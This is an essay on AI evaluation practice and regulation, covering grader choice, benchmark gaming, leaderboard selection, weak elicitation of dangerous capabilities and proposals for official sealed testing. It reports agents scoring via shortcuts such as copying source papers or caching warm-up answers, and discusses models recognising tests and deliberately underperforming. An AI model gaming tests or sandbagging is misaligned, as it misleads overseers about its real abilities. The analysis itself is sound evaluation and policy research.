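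The share of answers judged unsafe varied more when the grader changed (median standard deviation 0.155) than when the prompt set changed (0.099). This pattern held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

The prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, show how far apart the graders can be.

| Grader taken from | What counts towards an unsafe verdict | Share of answers judged unsafe |
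|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer instead of a refusal | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Raising an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance that violates policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

These graders define "unsafe" differently, so none of them is necessarily wrong. An unsafe rate is close to a method-defined measurand, like the Howard mould count, and means little unless the grader is named. A developer that wanted a low rate could use the narrowest definition of harm without misreporting anything.

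The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under most combinations, and Gemma-2 was always among the three safest. Ranks in the middle were less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved by nine places. The choice of grader therefore matters most when a buyer or regulator compares models of similar safety.

The information given to the grader can also affect its verdict. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared its own question-answering system with a simpler one. On a two-point scale for correctness, its system scored 0.060 higher when the grader was given a record of how the system had worked, and 0.010 lower when the grader was given only the answers. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, so a developer that reported only the first would be claiming an advantage that the evidence does not support.

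### Full marks without the skill

AI agents, which can search the web, read files and run programs, may also score well on a test without using the skill it is supposed to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 records of agents' work on 15 benchmarks to see how often this happened.

The study counted a run as a failure only if the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the final score overstated the agent's ability as a result. If an agent opened a file of hidden answers but did not use them, the run did not count. The agent did not have to do anything clever, though. On one benchmark, the grading program gave full marks to an empty submission, and that counted as a failure because the score was false.

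Frontier Science had the highest failure rate, at 67% (331 of 494 records). Its questions come from published papers, and agents often found the source paper and copied the solution. The 494 records were the runs that passed, out of 960 attempts, so these failures made up about a third of all attempts. AutoLab, a set of research and optimisation tasks, had failures in 24 of 36 records. No other benchmark exceeded 22%, and five had none.

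Shao and colleagues could measure the inflation in five cases, where it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Frontier Science, answers that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85, while other answers averaged 0.40. In another case, a speed test used the same data for the warm-up and the timed run. The agent stored its answers during the warm-up, so the timed run measured how fast it could look them up.

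The rates should be read with some caution. Five of the groups contained only records that had already looked suspicious. A language model judged the records, and it missed about a quarter of the copied solutions in a check against 53 hand-labelled records. Several of the researchers work on Tencent's Hunyuan team, and four of the five benchmarks without failures were internal suites.

The developer decides whether the agent may search the web, which sites to block and whether to discard suspicious runs, and these choices can affect the score. Two developers could report scores on the same benchmark even though only one of them had blocked the source papers.

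### Private testing on a public leaderboard

These measurements show that a developer could gain from its choices, but not whether developers choose settings for that reason. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time.

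Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies privately tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before launching Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. A company could then release the best-scoring variant and leave the rest unpublished. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories in that period.

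To show that chance alone could raise a model's score, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The operators, now called Arena, replied that the error margins of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that picks the best of many variants benefits from this noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would initially score about 20 points too high on average.

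Arena's stronger point is that the advantage fades, because new visitors keep voting after the release and their votes were not part of the selection. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of comparisons instead of half. It also objected that the much larger gains in the paper came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between variants. The paper gives about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the effect.

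Variants can also differ in quality, in which case releasing the best one gives users a better model. Arena considers this a benefit of its site. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. The software developer Simon Willison replied that this missed the main issue, because companies could still choose a winner and quietly withdraw the others. The public then doesn't learn how many variants the company tried.

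The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena has an interest too, because it depends on developers' cooperation. It promised that a score from a company that had tested more than ten models in parallel would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), updated that September, restricts the leaderboard to generally available models and provides for a public log of changes in method.

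### Scores at product launches

The most direct evidence of deliberate selection concerns Llama 4. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model that customers could download had all the advertised scores. This is one person's account, given in an interview.

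The same work describes a different problem with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI advertised the model partly through its results on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that it had paid Epoch AI to create. The two organisations kept the arrangement secret until o3's release, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This shows that OpenAI had an undisclosed connection to the benchmark, but not that it misused that connection.

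Launch reports often compare models tested in different ways. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 reports on models whose weights anyone can download. In 22, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from elsewhere. They reran the rivals under one setup in only eight. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation. Language models classified the reports, and no human has checked the classifications so far. The sample excludes closed models and models without a published paper.

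A developer that copies a rival's published score may be favouring the rival, because the score probably comes from settings that suited the rival's model. Rerunning the rival's model puts every system through the same procedure, but the developer then controls the scaffold and may have tuned it for its own model. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that developers' own coding scores for Claude and Gemini models are 2 to 4% above the best results with open scaffolds, and attributes the difference to decisions about the scaffold.

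Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover only 10.3% of the possible pairings of configuration and benchmark. Many of the gaps are expected, since nobody would test a text model on images or an old model on a new benchmark. Lin and Lin could not tell whether the missing results were worse than the published ones. They also found that the scores for 38 of the benchmarks came from conflicting procedures.

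### Looking for inflated scores

Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with those of independent testers for one leading model from each of eight developers and found no significant difference for any of them. If developers regularly chose settings that favored their own models, their scores should be higher. The table leaves out Mistral's model because its comparison score came from a third party.

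| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |

Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI obtained, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points in the developers' favor. That difference could easily be due to chance, given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores. The comparison rules out large exaggeration on GPQA Diamond, but for a single model it would not detect a gap smaller than about 4 to 6 points, such as an advantage of the size found in coding. GPQA Diamond also needs no scaffold, so the comparison does not cover the choice of scaffold, which has some of the largest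 effects on scores.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks that developers appeared to optimise for and once from the others. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher on the paper's scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is evidence against widespread and severe inflation, though the comparison could miss a modest bias or one confined to a few launches.

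The comparisons suggest that most developers do not exaggerate much on simple, well-known tests that outsiders can repeat. Llama 4 fits this pattern, since its GPQA score was within the margin of error despite LeCun's account of the launch. Agent tests give developers more room for selection and are harder to repeat, and the evidence for and against exaggeration is weaker there. A developer that reports a score with its own scaffold may want to flatter the model, but it may also want to show what customers will get, because many will use that scaffold.

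### Low scores on dangerous tests

A developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards can get a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities through weak elicitation, without falsifying anything. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says elicitation should aim to find what a model could do with the effort a motivated criminal would make. That effort includes further training, better prompts and more computing power. The test should also use a version of the model without the safety measures that make it refuse requests.

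A developer has no obvious point at which to stop, since it can always make another improvement. Google DeepMind considers it too conservative to require that a developer's effort always exceed a likely attacker's, but does not say how much effort is enough. A developer can therefore stop early and still describe its effort as reasonable.

A negative result is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the test would probably have missed it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out the mathematics. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the test gives a positive result for models with the capability and how often it does for models without it. The table assumes that the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous before the test.

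| Chance of a positive result if the model is dangerous | Chance of a positive result if it is not | Probability that the model is dangerous after one negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 9% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% |
| 20% | 0% | 44% |

Testers can estimate the first column by running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. This works less well if the new model recognises the test and holds back.

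Strong elicitation can change test results a lot. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that better elicitation changed results on some agent tasks much more than a newer version of the model did. In the cybersecurity audit, a simpler change, a longer output limit, raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.3% to 81.4%. A regulator who saw only the lower score could have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about security.

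Public documents often do not show how hard a developer tried to draw out a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks on this point. The developer's framework lists suitable techniques and says that tests must avoid underestimating the model, but does not explain why these techniques would match an attacker's effort. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) finds that developers vary considerably in how they report tests of chemical and biological knowledge. One report warns that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", which means they cannot establish that the model is safe.

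An outside tester would directly prove that a developer's elicitation was weak by getting a clearly higher score from the same model on the same dangerous task. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 described here is less direct. It shows that low scores can be misleading and that developers do not always justify their methods, but not how often developers have understated a dangerous capability.

An outside tester may get lower scores than the developer would. In the coding examples, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with their own developers' scaffolds than with general ones. On a danger test, an outsider has less reason to want a low score but may know less about how to get the best out of the model. If the developer's expertise produces the high coding scores, a danger test run without that expertise could miss the same abilities.

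Even a clear gap between the two results would leave the motive uncertain, because the developer might have lacked time or not known of the better method. Internal records would be stronger evidence if they showed that the developer had already obtained a higher result and reported the lower one as the model's full ability, since that would rule out ignorance. Much greater effort on coding tests than on weapons tests would be weaker evidence, because the developer also has a commercial reason to focus on coding.

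## Who should choose the method for testing AI models?

Legislators have mostly let AI developers choose how to test their own models. The main laws on advanced AI require developers to assess certain risks and tell the public or a regulator something about their methods, but none names a benchmark, scaffold or grader. The most specific quality requirements are in a European code of practice that companies sign voluntarily.

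### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this group. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. The Act does not list the protocols. Until technical standards exist, developers can rely on the July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI.

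Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art. They must match the effort that realistic attackers could make, give the model tools like those it will have in use, and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. The details go to the Commission's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

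California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that tested a model without tools and gave it one attempt at each task would probably comply if its framework allowed this and it described the test truthfully.

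New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes a similar approach but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The US standards agency, NIST, has drafted voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluation, AI 800-2, which recommends practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

| Rule | Names a method | Sets a quality floor | Requires disclosure | Binding now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
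| EU AI Act | No | Yes, in general terms | Mainly to the Commission | Yes |
| EU code of practice | No | Yes, including for elicitation | Mainly to the Commission | On signatories |
| California SB 53 | No | No | To the public | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | To the public | From January 2027 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | No | Recommends good practice | Recommends it | No |

SB 53's reports cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. If the law counts operations the same way the paper does, a developer could release a leading model in California without having to tell the public how it tested the model.

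### What developers disclose

Disclosure lets outsiders judge a method while leaving the choice to the developer, but only if the developer reports the details that affect the result. STREAM is a checklist of such details for tests of chemical and biological risk. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares three reports from spring 2025 with this checklist, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

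At least one report fully met eight of the 23 applicable criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The best-documented tests of o3 and Claude Opus 4 at least partly met about half of the criteria, and those of Gemini about a quarter.

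Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When the researchers added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others, though the humans had taken a harder version of one of them.

OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a test of troubleshooting in virology, using a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology. But OpenAI probably could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio had not yet published it.

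The researchers had all helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying, and the three reports predate it. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most, and they think reporting has since become more detailed. The findings are therefore a poor guide to reports from late 2026, but they show what developers left out when no checklist existed.

Academic papers have the same problem. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe trying to find out why two reports gave scores about ten points apart for the same model on SWE-bench Verified. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had also changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not decide which score to cite.

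They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each describes its tests. Four papers on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66, and eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running the model, so a reader could not tell whether a score came from one attempt or the best of a thousand. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and another scorer might have judged borderline cases differently. Still, the agent papers disclosed less, though the scaffold and the number of attempts matter most for agents.

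*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for recording test results. It has fields for who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and what software and settings they used. When two results conflict, the database keeps both. Contributors can leave out what they do not know, which makes the format easy to adopt but also lets a developer omit a setting it would rather not disclose. A law could make some of these fields compulsory with little extra work for developers, who already have the information.

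Developers have reasons to keep some details private. A full account of how to bring out a model's knowledge of weapons would help an attacker, and a good scaffold has commercial value. The STREAM comparison suggests that the developer give the full account to an independent party, which would publicly confirm that the elicitation followed good practice.

### One measure for every developer

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that all developers should report one common measure, which could also support shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before:

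perplexity = e^L, where L is the average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and L is the loss. A model that always gave the actual next piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it one half would have a perplexity of 2, so lower perplexity is better.

Loss appeals to regulators because measuring it requires no scaffold or grader, which removes many of the choices that affect benchmark scores. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from the kind of prediction that loss measures, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. He proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

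But someone still has to choose the text on which loss is measured. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, point out that OpenAI measured its 13 models on material from its own codebase. By that measure, the loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Another developer can't repeat the measurement without OpenAI's code, and if OpenAI published the code, it could end up in other models' training data. Batzner and colleagues found that perplexity scores also depend on the software implementation. A common limit would need a common text, held by someone other than the developers, and one program for calculating the score.

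Kaplan welcomed the proposal in December but objected to a limit based on loss alone. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well, but this second stage doesn't affect the loss figure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores he used, which come from Anthropic's own index of general ability.

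| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. The limit might also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

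Part of this evidence relies on an index that Anthropic calculates for itself, but the basic point about the second stage does not depend on it. Pachocki had also proposed using other measurements, so his position is closer to Kaplan's than the objections suggest. Kaplan would keep the loss figure and also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Each of these additional measurements would again require choices about tasks, tools and grading.

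A more modest proposal is for regulators to require every developer to use the same testing program. Batzner and colleagues cite a case in which LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a general-knowledge benchmark with one program and 48.8 with another. Under a common requirement, a developer could not gain those 15 points by switching programs.

A mandated method carries the risk that a fault in the common software affects everyone. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested seven model configurations with the same questions, prompts and rules for reading answers. In their first version of one benchmark, the correct answer to all 500 questions was option A. A program that always answered A would have scored 100% on that version and 23.8% after they shuffled the options.

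Some models also failed because their answers did not fit the required format. On mathematics tests, for example, Phi-4-Reasoning often gave no final answer that the program could extract. Manik and Wang count this as a real weakness because a customer's software could have the same trouble. That is reasonable for a buyer comparing products, but the same low score would be misleading on a test of dangerous knowledge, since a criminal can read an answer in any format.

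### A minimum standard of elicitation

The EU code sets a minimum standard for elicitation and lets developers choose how to meet it. A developer can use the scaffold that suits its model, which avoids the format problem, but weak elicitation is not allowed. EPA's rule on sufficiently sensitive methods sets a similar minimum for wastewater tests.

An enforceable minimum standard for testing has to cover particular choices, such as the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of independent attempts. A developer that allows the model one attempt will probably report that it failed, while an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed.

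| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

The rule could also require a positive control, in which the developer's procedure must detect the capability most of the time in a model known to have it.

The code's wording, "state of the art", is less concrete. Its meaning changes as the field advances, so the minimum standard stays current, but a developer cannot be sure beforehand that its effort will satisfy the AI Office. A fixed list of techniques would make the requirements clearer in advance, but it would soon be obsolete. A regulator could publish a list, revise it every few months, and judge each developer's compliance by the version in force when testing began.

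The code also ties the required effort to realistic attackers, but estimates of what attackers can do will differ, and a developer has an incentive to assume they are unskilled. Whoever writes the minimum requirements should therefore also specify the attacker's budget, skills and time.

### Testing by governments and independent bodies

Even with a good minimum standard, the developer still runs the test. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported much more honestly once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them, and some people in the AI industry now accept a version of the case for independent testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation should require testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to host some voluntarily.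 According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will come from several organisations and see the same internal systems and data as the company's own risk teams.

Unlike other outside testers, an embedded evaluator can see the developer's best scaffold and check whether the safety team got a higher score than it published.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, already tests models itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The network had stronger defences than AISI's earlier one, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run without human help, while an older model, GPT-5.6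 Sol, never did.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not describe the versions the public can use, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. The simulation also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Stating these conditions lets readers see how each one affected the result. The missing defenders and the extra access made the attack easier, so the result does not show that the models could break into a well-defended company from outside. The setup error also shows that official testers make mistakes, and that they should have to disclose their methods too.

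Independence also depends on who controls what the tester can publish. METR, the independent testing organisation, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

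METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on unpublished evidence. That is much better than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on material that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations. If a regulator could read the full version, someone outside the arrangement could check the reasoning while Anthropic kept its secrets from competitors.

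The programme is also voluntary, so a company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement. A law that followed the Gujarat reform would have the regulator assign the evaluators and pay them from a common fund. Few people have the skills, so a few organisations would do much of the work. Regulators would also have to watch for evaluators who hope to be hired by the companies they assess.

### Leaving developers free while the science is young

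Developers already set most of the terms of testing. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes published frameworks in which each developer says in advance which capabilities it will look for, how and when it will test, and how the results will affect a release.

The best argument for this freedom is that nobody yet knows which tests predict harm. The Forum describes a demanding kind of test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with help from a model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. If a law had prescribed multiple-choice questions, a developer would have had less reason to pay for an experiment like this. Similarly, a law passed in early 2025 might have required the easier version of the virology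 test just before a better one appeared. Codex's trouble replacing its defining methods suggests that a test can remain mandatory long after it stops being useful.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* aims to get developers to disclose more, but it accepts part of this argument, namely that they may have good reason to weigh different kinds of evidence together and not bind themselves to a single score. It asks them to publish, before testing, an indicative set of results that would make them more worried. They could revise the set later, but only openly.

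Uncertainty is a good reason not to prescribe one test, but a weaker reason to let a developer choose its method after seeing the results or keep the choice secret. Developers are also under pressure to release, and the same comparison notes that they sometimes test under tight deadlines. A developer with full discretion decides how much evidence is enough and when the product goes on sale.

### Tests that models outgrow, memorise or recognise

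A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. This is a particular problem for safety because, as the LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains, companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's abilities stay below some level, and a test that every new model passes cannot show that. The problem can develop quickly. In AISI's simulations, a model first completed the earlier, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by December two models had beaten the hardest one AISI had built. A law that required testing on either network would already need amending.

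Testers could instead use unsolved problems, such as the collections of open mathematical problems the essay mentions, which cannot run out in the same way. But unsolved problems can't be used to test for every danger, since no responsible tester would ask a model to design a new pathogen and then check whether it works.

Public tests can also leak into training data. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions on a test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a random 30%. It will score 58%, because it gets the memorised questions right and solves 40% of the rest. The inflated score makes the developer look better on a coding benchmark, but on a danger test it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A cautious regulator might tolerate that error, but a company faced with costly safeguards would reasonably object. Keeping the questions secret prevents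 most leaks, but then outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good.

Secrecy doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is in a test, because an artificial situation can reveal the test even if the model hasn't seen the questions before. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People would do so about 92% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then.

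How much this matters depends on what the test measures. A test of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its user, loses much of its value once the model knows it is being tested, but a test of ability is spoiled only if the model also holds back. If a model can complete 80% of a set of tasks, but recognises three quarters of them as tests and deliberately fails those, it will score 20%. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make cars behave differently during tests, whereas a model might learn to do so in training without its developer intending it.

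Testers can make tasks more realistic. For example, a simulated network without a planted route may contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than an obvious puzzle does. Testers can also train a copy of the model directly on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to keep failing them, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use, as Europe does with on-board fuel data. None of these methods proves that a model is not holding back, which is one reason Kaplan wants developers to track the ability to evade monitoring as a separate measure.

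### A sealed official test that settles disputes

These positions are compatible if the law treats routine testing and disputes differently, as medicines regulators do. A developer could use its own setup for routine testing, subject to minimum requirements and disclosure rules, while a sealed official setup would be used to settle disputes. No jurisdiction has such a system for AI. The EU comes closest, because the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and demand technical access. But the Act does not specify the setup for such a test or make its result conclusive.

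Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of a class of realistic hacking tasks. Before release, the developer reports a score of 42% and gives the regulator a sealed record of the exact model, scaffold, prompts and number of attempts allowed. A few weeks later, an outside researcher gets a much higher score, and the regulator orders the official test.

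The official laboratory has 600 unpublished tasks and draws 200 at random. It turns off the safeguards and runs the model once with a standard scaffold and once with the developer's own, with the same generous computing budget each time. Under a rule fixed beforehand, the higher score counts, because an attacker would use whichever setup worked better. The model completes 47% of the tasks with the standard scaffold and 58% with the developer's. If the laboratory had used only the standard scaffold, the extra safeguards would not have applied to the model.

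With 200 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard deviation of the score is about 3.5 points. Taking the higher of two scores biases the result upward by up to about 2 points, just as a factory gains by reporting the lowest of several readings. A fair procedure would subtract this bias, leaving 56%. Whether 56% is enough depends on the decision rule.

| Decision rule | Score at which safeguards become compulsory | Result for a corrected score of 56% |
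|---|---|---|
| No allowance for uncertainty | 50% | Safeguards required |
| Uncertainty counts in the developer's favour | Above about 57% | No safeguards required |
| Uncertainty counts against the developer | Above about 43% | Safeguards required |

It makes sense to give a driver the benefit of the doubt over a speeding fine, but a legislature could reasonably resolve doubt against the developer when a model might help attack a power grid, especially since the consequence is safeguards rather than a punishment. Testing more tasks would reduce the range of uncertain results under any of these rules.

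The official test would influence routine testing even if the regulator seldom used it. Suppose that in past tests the official setup produced scores averaging 8 points higher than a developer's own, and the difference had a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer would then need a score of 32% or less in its own test to be about 98% sure of staying below 50% in the official one. It could also improve its own elicitation until the two setups agreed, which is what the regulator wants.

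Keeping the tasks secret is hard. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can read the questions in its logs. If it runs on the regulator's computers, the regulator has to protect the model file, which thieves and foreign governments would want. The most practical arrangement may be a locked-down system on the developer's premises that only the official testers can read. Even then, the laboratory should retire tasks after using them, so its 600 tasks would last for three disputes.

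A legislature would also have to decide whether passing the official test protects the developer from other legal claims. Amodei thinks that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under that rule, the official test would determine whether the safeguards were compulsory, but a court could still consider evidence that the company knew its model was dangerous, such as higher scores on the developer's own tests.

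The rule about scaffolds should be reversed for advertised scores. Customers want to know what they will get, so the official laboratory would test the version on sale, with the tools supplied, and report the average of a fixed number of runs.

### Where the comparison with chemicals and cars fails

The amount of mercury in a bottle of waste water does not depend on the chemist's skill or the instrument used. An AI model's ability depends partly on how much effort people put into using it, and that effort has no natural end point. If someone releases a better scaffold six months after the test, the same model can do things that no tester saw. A pass for an AI model should therefore expire, or lapse when a much better way of using the model appears.

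Chemists also know roughly what dose of mercury harms people, so the limit has a meaning independent of the test. Nobody has established what score on a hacking test corresponds to a given risk of a real attack. Until someone does, a threshold such as 50% is meaningful only for a particular set of tasks, scaffold and budget. A legislature that sets the threshold without specifying those leaves much of the decision to whoever runs the test.

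Publishing a test can also affect the AI models it is meant to measure, because the test can enter the next model's training data without anyone trying to cheat. Publishing the reference method for mercury does not change the water being tested. Regulators of cars and medicines have had to deal with people who studied the official test, but they could assume that publishing it would not by itself change the car or tablet.

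In some respects AI is easier to regulate. Chimney gas disappears and a car wears out, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for years, so in a dispute a regulator can test the same model that the developer tested. This requires a rule on keeping copies, because companies sometimes change the model behind a name without announcing it, as Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi note. There are also few enough products that an official laboratory could test every major model from the leading companies, whereas a medicines agency cannot retest every batch of tablets. Deterrence would then not depend on the chance of an inspection.
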